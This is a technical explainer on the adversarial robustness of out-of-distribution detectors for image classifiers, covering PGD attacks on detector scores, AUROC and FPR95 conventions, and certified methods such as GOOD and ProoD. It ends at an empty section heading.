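# The missing standard benchmark for robust out-of-distribution detection

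## Out-of-distribution detectors and the attacks that fool them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Inputs from the same source as the training pictures are in-distribution (ID), while OOD inputs come from elsewhere and usually show something not on the list. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Pictures of apples and mountains are OOD for that classifier. A detector flags such inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer, and a robust detector should still do so when someone has altered the input to fool it.

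### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images

For an image $x$, a neural classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no output for "none of these". A CIFAR-10 classifier therefore has to divide the full probability among airplane, bird and the other eight classes even when the picture shows an apple.

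An even split of probability across the classes would signal doubt, but even splits are uncommon. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a modest lead in one logit into a large lead in probability. With ten classes, a class whose logit is 5 higher than each of the others gets a probability of 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

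Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input multiplied by a growing factor eventually enters a region that extends to infinity. There, for almost any input, one class's logit grows faster than the others, so its probability approaches 1. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But they also measured high confidence on real images unlike the training data. A CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and still averaged 80% on SVHN, a set of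 photographed house numbers.

### From a score to a decision

The gap between 95% and 80% is small, but a detector can use it. A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input as OOD when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$, so a high score means that the input looks ID. Some papers use the opposite sign. Developers can set the threshold from ID images alone, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

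The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

MSP discards some information. Adding 4 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so MSP depends only on the differences between logits and not on their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the level by using the negative of a quantity called the energy. With their scaling constant, the temperature, set to 1, the score is

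$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i(x)}$$

In one published example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have almost the same MSP (1.0 and 0.99), but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy formula, but first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes have high logits whatever the image shows.

The Mahalanobis score works one layer earlier, on the network's internal features $h(x)$, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ over the training images, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features spread around those means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean,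 measured in units of that spread:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. With ID as the positive class, this is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. The same improvement can look much larger on one metric than on the other. Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

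### Perturbations and projected gradient descent

All of these figures are for images that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, chosen to make a model's output for $x+\delta$ wrong. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. The most common measure of size is the maximum norm, which requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With a radius of 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255.

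Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, or prepare the attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. White-box attacks are generally stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist perturbations. It was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attack and 64% accurate against black-box ones.

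The white-box attack in that work was projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack. Against a classifier, PGD tries to raise the loss $J$, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the radius around it.
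2. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations.

In one line, with $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for the set of permitted images around $x$, the update is

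$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} J(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Nothing in the procedure requires $J$ to be a classification loss. An attacker who wants an OOD image to pass as ID replaces $J$ with the detection score $S$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} S(x^{t})\big)\Big)$$

With a minus sign in front of $\alpha$, the same rule lowers the score of an ID image until the detector rejects it.

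A small calculation shows how little this takes. The SVHN image in the example from Liu and colleagues has an energy score of 7.11. Suppose that the threshold is 9, so that the detector correctly flags the image. The image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the gradient of the score has an average size of 0.2 per value (like the threshold, an invented figure). A single step with $\alpha = 1/255$ then raises the score by approximately

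$$3072 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.2 \approx 2.4$$

The new score is about 9.5, and the detector accepts a house number as an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, although no pixel value has changed by more than one brightness level. Each change raises the score only slightly, but there are thousands of them. If the radius is also 1/255, the projection cancels any further step in the same direction. With a larger radius, the score can keep rising.

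Fort (2022) obtained this effect on a real detector in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. The classifier was a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10. An airplane picture began at a Mahalanobis distance of about 2,800, typical of OOD images. Repeated gradient-sign steps reduced the distance to about 600, well inside the ID range, which raised the score defined above from about −2,800 to −600. Fort then attacked 128 OOD images and left the ID images unchanged. At a change of 1/255, AUROC fell from 94.28% to 27.48% for MSP and from 97.98% to 41.33% for the Mahalanobis score. Values below 50% mean that the attacked OOD images usually score higher than ID images. A variant of the Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, still had an AUROC of 71.84%.

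It is too early to conclude that the variant is robust. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because finding the exact worst case would require searching every permitted perturbation, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. When PGD fails, either no fooling image exists within the radius or the search missed it. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that such misses are common for classifiers, and that a poorly chosen step size can be enough to cause one. Fort ran 30 steps at a step size he describes as arbitrary.

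### Detectors on finished classifiers and detectors with special training

MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score are post-hoc detectors, which means a developer can add them to an already trained classifier without changing its parameters. They are easy to adopt because they require no retraining, but they inherit any sensitivity to perturbations that the classifier has.

Other methods change the training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train with an additional set of outlier images, so that the detector also learns to recognise kinds of anomaly that were not in the set. For a classifier, the quantity to minimise is

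$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[L_{\text{CE}}(p(x), U)\big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class $y$ a low probability. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises predictions on outliers that differ from the uniform distribution $U$, using the cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. At test time the score can still be plain MSP, because outlier exposure changes only the classifier. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 of the CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 8.5%.

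A network trained to give low confidence on outliers can still give high confidence on inputs close to them. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in a similar way, with noise images as outliers. On new noise images, its average top probability was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and AUROC was 100%. They then ran PGD from the noise images with a large radius of 0.3, or about 77/255. The average top probability rose to 98.5% and AUROC fell to 3.2%.

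Adversarial training addresses this weakness by putting the attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the developer looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a damaging perturbation of each training image, and ordinary training then reduces the loss on the perturbed image. When Hein and colleagues applied the idea to their noise images, the average top probability under the same attack was 11% and AUROC was 99.9%. Chen and colleagues extended it to real outlier images in ALOE, which perturbs both the ID images and the outliers during training. Their CIFAR-10 results allow a comparison of the different kinds of training. The figures are averages over six OOD datasets, with both ID and OOD test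 images attacked using ten PGD steps at a radius of 1/255.

| Detector | Training of the classifier | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, ID and OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ordinary | 91.61% | 10.34% |
| Mahalanobis | ordinary | 88.53% | 32.54% |
| Outlier exposure | ordinary, plus outliers | 98.54% | 25.13% |
| Adversarial training | perturbed ID images | 87.23% | 66.73% |
| Adversarial training with outlier exposure | perturbed ID images, unperturbed outliers | 97.76% | 78.39% |
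| ALOE | perturbed ID images, perturbed outliers | 98.34% | 91.26% |

Outlier exposure scores best without an attack but is among the worst under attack, so a ranking on clean images is a poor guide to robustness. ALOE loses only seven points, but this result needs some caution because Chen and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack, and 1/255 is a very small radius. ALOE also lost more on the harder CIFAR-100, where it fell from 83.72% to 61.20%.

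### The lack of a common test

Fort and Chen et al. both attacked MSP with a perturbation limit of 1/255. One study reported an AUROC of 27% and the other 10%. They used different networks, ID and OOD data, and numbers of attack steps, and Fort attacked only the OOD inputs. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed to the gap. A new defence tested in one set-up could not be ranked against a defence tested in the other.

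In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, an April 2024 survey of research on OOD inputs and adversarial examples, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues report (section 7.1) that robust OOD detection has no standard evaluation comparable to OpenOOD or AutoAttack. OpenOOD, the library that Zhang and colleagues describe, tests OOD detectors on fixed sets of unattacked images. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks into a standard test of classifiers that needs no tuning by the user. Work on robust detectors has instead relied on differing attack criteria. Karunanayake and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to compare methods or determine the state of the art, and they call for a standardised approach.

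Recent studies still assemble their tests from earlier papers. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), for instance, runs two variants of PGD from previous studies over a range of radii. Partial attempts at a shared test have appeared since the survey, but as of October 2026 none had become an accepted standard.

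## What an attack on a detector aims at and how the result is scored

A classifier with a detector in front of it decides whether to accept each image and, if so, which class to assign. An attacker can try to corrupt either decision or both. Papers on robust detection differ in which of these attacks they test and how they score the outcome.

### Three goals

Chen and colleagues illustrate two of the goals with a classifier of traffic signs. In one example, the attacker perturbs a picture of a mailbox, for which the classifier has no class, until the detector accepts it. The classifier then has to choose a known class and may report a stop sign. In the other, the attacker perturbs a real stop sign until the detector rejects it, and the system fails to react. A third goal, that of the joint attack, is to make the classifier label the stop sign as some other sign while the detector raises no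 alarm.

In the three success conditions below, $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $y$ is the correct class, $S$ is the detection score and $\tau$ is the threshold.

| Goal | Starting image | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| An OOD input passes as ID | OOD | $S(x+\delta) \ge \tau$ |
| The detector rejects an ID input | ID | $S(x+\delta) < \tau$ |
| The classifier errs and the detector stays silent | ID | $f(x+\delta) \ne y$ and $S(x+\delta) \ge \tau$ |

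The last two goals start from the same images but require opposite scores. An attacker who wants a stop sign rejected must lower its score, while one who wants it misread without an alarm must change the class and keep the score high. A detector that withstands one attack may therefore be weak against the other. With an OOD image, the attacker only needs the detector to accept it, because every class the classifier could assign is wrong.

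### Robust OOD detection and unified robustness

Karunanayake and colleagues divide the literature into two problems. They write $g(x)=1$ when the detector accepts an input and $g(x)=0$ when it flags it. Robust OOD detection requires the correct decision for every perturbation within the radius:

$$\forall\, \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon: \quad g(x+\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is ID} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

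Here the attacker targets the detector, and the classifier does not appear in the formula. Unified robustness, in its main form, puts the perturbation on the classifier and leaves the detector's inputs clean:

$$\forall\, \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon: \quad f(x+\delta) = f(x), \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is ID} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Karunanayake and colleagues also include a second group of methods under unified robustness. These methods flag perturbed images with the same technique that flags OOD inputs, rather than keeping the classifier correct on them. To score such a method, a tester treats clean ID images as one class and both OOD and perturbed ID images as the other.

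The two problems have incompatible requirements for a perturbed ID image, since the detector must accept it in robust OOD detection but flag it in the second form of unified robustness.

The joint attack also fits poorly into this scheme. A detector that meets the first definition perfectly accepts every perturbed ID image, including those that the classifier gets wrong, so every successful attack on the classifier is also a successful joint attack. The main form of unified robustness rules out joint attacks on correctly classified images, but only by requiring that the classifier never change its answer. It would be enough that, for each perturbation, either the classifier is right or the detector raises an alarm, but neither formula expresses this weaker condition.

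### Whether a slightly perturbed ID image is still ID

Chen and colleagues take the first position explicitly. They consider only perturbations that preserve the meaning of the image, and they stipulate that $x$ and $x+\delta$ then belong to the same distribution. A stop sign with invisible noise is still a stop sign, so the detector should let it through. With $\Omega(x)$ for the set of permitted perturbations, their detection error counts mistakes on both sides:

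$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}} \max_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} \mathbb{1}[g(x+\delta)=0] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{OOD}} \max_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} \mathbb{1}[g(x+\delta)=1]\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An ID image counts as an error if any permitted perturbation makes the detector reject it.

To support this position, they also ran ten steps of PGD against the classifier alone, at a radius of 1/255, and measured how often nine detectors flagged the resulting images. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues conclude that such images are closer to ID than to OOD.

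The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean ID images flags the other 5%. On CIFAR-100, five of the nine detectors flagged attacked images less often than that, and MSP flagged almost none. By those detectors' scores, the attacked images looked more typical of ID data than clean images did. PGD against a classifier often produces high confidence in a wrong class, and MSP uses high confidence to identify ID data. So a low flagging rate may only mean that the attack fooled the detector as well as the classifier. The experiment also covers only one very small radius, and the argument that an attacked image keeps its meaning becomes weaker as perturbations grow.

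Other researchers treat the same behaviour as failure. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, count a classifier-attacked ID image as something to flag, and *TriScore* still did so in 2026. By contrast, Chen and colleagues report "1−FPR", the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and treat a low value as the correct outcome. Their value for MSP on CIFAR-10 is 10.75%, which under the other reading is an FPR95 of 89.25%, a very poor score.

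Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) take an intermediate view in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. They argue that whether a perturbed ID image is still ID depends on the perturbation. A change that resembles ordinary camera noise leaves the image ID, but other changes of the same size may be so atypical that the image should arguably count as OOD. They see no such ambiguity for OOD images, since no imperceptible change should turn an apple into a member of the CIFAR-10 classes. In their tests they attack only OOD images. The reason they give is that robustness on ID images usually lowers classification accuracy, which they wanted to avoid.

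The disagreement is about what the detector is for, and measurement cannot settle it. A detector meant to find unfamiliar content should accept the perturbed stop sign, while one meant to warn of likely classification errors should flag it whenever the classifier gets it wrong. Test designers have to state which of these behaviors they reward.

### How AUROC depends on the side under attack

Two testers who agree on the goal can still obtain very different AUROC values from the same detector. Suppose a detector scores four ID images 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four OOD images 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The ID image scores higher in all 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so AUROC without an attack is 16/16. Now suppose an attacker can move any score by up to 0.26.

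| Side under attack | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 16/16 = 100% |
| OOD only | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.56, 0.46 | 13/16 = 81% |
| ID only | 0.64, 0.54, 0.44, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 13/16 = 81% |
| Both | 0.64, 0.54, 0.44, 0.34 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.56, 0.46 | 3/16 = 19% |

An attack on one side reverses a pair when its two scores are less than 0.26 apart, which is true of three pairs. Attacking both sides doubles the limit to 0.52, and thirteen pairs fall within it because most of the gaps are between 0.3 and 0.5. Every row uses the same detector and attack strength, yet one tester would call the detector fairly robust and another would call it worse than chance.

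The dispute over perturbed ID images affects AUROC just as much. Suppose an attack on the classifier changes all four predicted classes but leaves the ID scores at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A tester who counts the attacked images as ID compares them with the clean OOD images and gets an AUROC of 100% (16/16 pairs). A tester who wants them flagged compares them with the clean ID images, which have the same scores, and gets 50%.

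That 50% depends on how ties are counted. Six of the 16 pairs are in the right order, six are in the wrong order and four are tied, and the standard formula gives half credit for each tie. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that under this formula a detector that returns the same score for every input still gets 50%, even though its scores carry no information. Their conservative AUROC gives no credit for ties, so it would be 0% for that detector and 6/16, or 38%, in the example. The choice didn't change any of the figures in their paper, but it can matter when an attack drives many scores to the top of the scale, where the computer's limited precision makes them equal.

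Detection error, which Chen and colleagues report as the minimum over all thresholds, behaves differently again under a strong attack. It can never exceed 50%, because a detector that accepts everything is right on every ID image and wrong on every OOD image. Under their attack on CIFAR-10, MSP and outlier exposure both reached this ceiling, although their AUROC values were 15 points apart. That gap has little practical meaning, because both detectors had become useless at every threshold.

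### Thresholds and the two meanings of FPR95

A deployed detector works at one threshold, and FPR95 is the usual way to report performance there. The name has two opposite meanings:

- With ID as the positive class, the convention used so far, it is the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.
- With OOD as the positive class, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD images. FPR95 is then the share of ID images that it also flags.

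A single successful attack can make the two FPR95 values very different. In the example, an attacker might raise one OOD score from 0.5 to 0.95 and leave the rest unchanged. With only four ID and four OOD images, a true positive rate of at least 95% requires classifying all four positives correctly. If ID is the positive class, the threshold is 0.6 and the detector accepts one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold must be above 0.95, so the detector also flags every ID image and FPR95 is 100%.

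Karunanayake and colleagues use ID as the positive class. Lorenz and colleagues, who built their test on OpenOOD, describe FPR95 the same way, as the share of samples that the detector wrongly takes for ID. But a benchmark's scoring code determines its positive class, even if the text describes it differently, so combining OpenOOD's figures with another paper's requires checking the code of both.

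Under the first meaning, when the attacker also perturbs ID images, the tester must still choose whether to set the threshold on clean or attacked ID scores. The last row of the table above shows the effect of this choice.

| ID scores used to set the threshold | Threshold | ID images rejected | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Attacked | 0.34 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

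FPR95 is 50% in one case and 100% in the other. Chen and colleagues' definition of the metric does not specify which ID images set the threshold. Using clean images is closer to practice, since a developer fixes the threshold before any attack. But the share of OOD images accepted then measures only part of the damage, so the tester also has to report the share of attacked ID images rejected. When only OOD images are attacked, the two thresholds are the same.

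### Joint success at a fixed false alarm rate

None of these figures measures the joint attack. AUROC and FPR95 ignore the predicted class, and accuracy under attack ignores the detector. A suitable measure has to fix how often the detector may disturb normal operation, because a detector that rejects everything would otherwise be unbeatable. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted false alarm rate, for example 5%, and let $\tau_\alpha$ be the highest threshold at which the detector flags at most that share of clean ID images. The joint success rate is then

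$$J_\alpha = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\Big[\,\exists\, \delta:\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\;\; f(x+\delta) \ne y,\;\; S(x+\delta) \ge \tau_\alpha \Big]$$

The same perturbation has to both fool the classifier and pass the detector. A tester also has to say whether the count includes images that the classifier already gets wrong without an attack.

Published figures sometimes allow a rough estimate of $J_\alpha$. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues at 1/255, an attack on the classifier reduced the accuracy of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 25.4%, so it misclassified 74.6% of the images, compared with about 6% before the attack. MSP flagged 10.75% of the images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Even if every flagged image was misclassified, about 64% of all images were misclassified and accepted. The attack did not target the detector, and one that did could have reached a higher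 rate. With ALOE, the classifier was 84% accurate under the same kind of attack, so at most 16% of the images were misclassified and accepted.

ALOE flagged slightly fewer attacked images than MSP on the ordinary network, 8.85% against 10.75%. Its advantage in this test came from its classifier, which the attack fooled far less often.

### Why an attacked AUROC is only an upper bound

Suppose now that the tester has fixed the goal, the side and the metric. The number that comes out still depends on how well the attack searched. Meinke and colleagues make this precise for attacks on OOD images. The worst-case AUROC compares each ID score with the highest score that any permitted perturbation of the OOD image can reach:

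$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{x \sim \text{ID},\; z \sim \text{OOD}}\Big[\, S(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} S(z') \Big]$$

Since an attack can miss the maximum but never exceed it, the attacked AUROC is always at least as high as the worst-case AUROC.

A detector's reported score under attack can be far higher than its score under a stronger attack. ATOM, a later defence by the group behind ALOE, trains on perturbed outliers selected for being hard to recognise. Karunanayake and colleagues list an attacked AUROC of 88.94% for it, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and a radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues retested the published CIFAR-10 network with stronger attacks at a radius of 0.01, less than a third as large. With SVHN as OOD data, the attacked AUROC was 8.6%, and for the CIFAR-100 version it was 0.2%.

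A newer attack can be weaker than an older one. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported an attacked AUROC of 48.2% for their network GOOD80, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. A year later, Meinke and colleagues retested the published network at the same radius and obtained 63.9%. Both figures are valid upper bounds, so the lower one is more informative. Unlike the later attack, the earlier one also tried fooling images found for other networks as starting points.

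Attacks on OOD images are especially prone to fail in this way. A classifier that performs well on ID data must respond to changes in the image, so it cannot be flat around ID images, but it can be flat around OOD images. If every unit in some ReLU layer receives a negative input, they all output zero and the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. A region with a high score may still lie within the radius, but the attack finds it only from a suitable starting point. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that the usual random start often placed the image in a flat region, where the attack got stuck.

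### How interval bound propagation gives a lower bound

A proof approaches the worst-case AUROC from the other direction. Instead of searching for a bad perturbation, the tester computes a ceiling that no permitted perturbation can exceed. If the ceiling for an OOD image lies below the score of an ID image, that pair is safe from any attack within the radius. The share of safe pairs is the guaranteed AUROC, and it can never be higher than the worst-case AUROC:

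$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{guaranteed}} \;\le\; \text{AUROC}_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}$$

This ordering can also be used to check published numbers. For a verification method by Berrada and colleagues, the survey's summary table lists an attacked AUROC of 26.97% and a guaranteed AUROC of 48.98%, which cannot both be right for the same network and test.

Both leading methods compute the ceiling with interval bound propagation. The idea is to replace every number in the network with a range. The range for each pixel value runs from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$. For each layer, the method computes the highest and lowest value that every unit could take, given the ranges from the layer before. To maximise a unit, it combines the upper ends of the inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of the inputs with negative weights. With $W^+$ and $W^-$ for the positive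 and negative parts of the weight matrix, $b$ for the constant terms and $\sigma$ for the ReLU function, the upper end is

$$\overline{z}_k = \sigma\big(W_k^{+}\,\overline{z}_{k-1} + W_k^{-}\,\underline{z}_{k-1} + b_k\big)$$

and exchanging $\overline{z}_{k-1}$ and $\underline{z}_{k-1}$ gives the lower end $\underline{z}_k$. The computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

A network with two inputs shows how this works and where it loses precision. Let the inputs be 0.5 and 0.4 and the radius 0.1, so that $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The network computes

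$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad S = 2h_1 - h_2$$

The unperturbed score is $2 \times 0.1 - 0.4 = -0.2$. Since $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 0.3 and $h_2$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the upper bound on the score is $2 \times 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.4$. The true maximum is only 0.2, because $h_1$ is largest at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2$ is smallest at $x_1 = 0.4$, and no single input can have both values of $x_1$. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound proves that the detector will flag every perturbed version of this input. With a threshold of 0.3, the bound is too loose to rule out a successful attack, although none exists.

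In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer. An ordinary network usually gets a ceiling so high that the guaranteed AUROC is 0%. Its actual worst-case AUROC may be higher, but the proof cannot show this. To get useful guarantees, researchers have to train the network so that the ceilings stay low.

### GOOD and ProoD

Bitterwolf and colleagues did this in GOOD, short for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection. Its score is MSP. The probability of class $k$ depends only on how far its logit exceeds each of the others, so an upper bound $U_{kl}$ on every difference $z_k - z_l$ gives a ceiling for the score:

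$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p_k(x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-U_{kl}}}$$

During training, the network learns to classify ID images as usual and to keep the largest of these differences small for a collection of outlier images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 provably gives no class a probability above 22.7% under any perturbation within a radius of 0.01. The lowest possible value for this upper limit is 10%.

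The method worked well when ID and OOD images were easy to tell apart. With SVHN as ID data and a radius of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was 97% or higher on all four OOD datasets, and classification accuracy was 96.3%. CIFAR-10 was harder because the outlier collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, still contained objects from CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. Forcing low confidence around all of these images also lowered confidence on ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained variants that enforce the guarantee only on the easier outliers. GOOD80, for example, enforces it on the easiest 80% of outliers, while GOOD100 enforces it on all of them.

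ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, separates the two tasks. A small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $p(i|x)$ that an image is ID, and interval bound propagation applies only to this network. A separate classifier of any design supplies class probabilities $p(y|x,i)$. The final output mixes them with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(1-p(i|x)\big)$$

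Even if an attacker drives the classifier to complete confidence, the final probability cannot exceed

$$\tfrac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p(i|x') + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

If the discriminator's output is proven to be at most 0.3 and there are ten classes, no class can get a probability above 37%. This requires one bound per image, whereas GOOD needs a bound for every pair of classes. The difference matters for CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 such pairs. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on it with the settings used for CIFAR-10, classification accuracy stayed below 25%.

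Meinke and colleagues also tested both methods and several others under the same conditions. In the following results, the ID data are CIFAR-10, the OOD data are CIFAR-100, the radius is 0.01 and the attacker perturbs only the OOD images. All methods that train on outliers used 80 Million Tiny Images. ACET is adversarial training on outliers, which Hein and colleagues first tried with noise images.

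| Method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 96.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 91.5% | 91.2% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 87.2% | 63.9% | 42.5% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.7% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| ProoD discriminator alone | – | 67.4% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 96.0% | 43.9% | 41.9% |

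A lower and an upper bound together can prove which detector is more robust, but attacked values alone cannot. GOOD100 has a worst-case AUROC of at least 54.5%, while that of ProoD is at most 43.9%, so GOOD100 is certainly more robust on these images. ProoD is just as certainly more robust than outlier exposure. ACET's rank remains unknown because its worst-case AUROC could lie anywhere from 0% to 80.5%, and the history of ATOM gives little reason to trust the upper end.

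The bounds still depend on the training and test data. In the survey's summary table, GOOD has a guaranteed AUROC of 67.78% on CIFAR-10 and ProoD has 48.98%. Each figure is an average over four OOD datasets, three of them shared by both methods. The fourth is uniform noise for GOOD (guaranteed AUROC 99%) and smoothed noise for ProoD (38%). Without the noise, GOOD averages 57% and ProoD 53%. The two methods were also trained on different outlier images. When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD100 on the same outliers as ProoD, both methods averaged 52.5% over the three shared datasets, so the 19-point gap in the table disappears when the training and test data match.

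### What the guarantee costs and which inputs it covers

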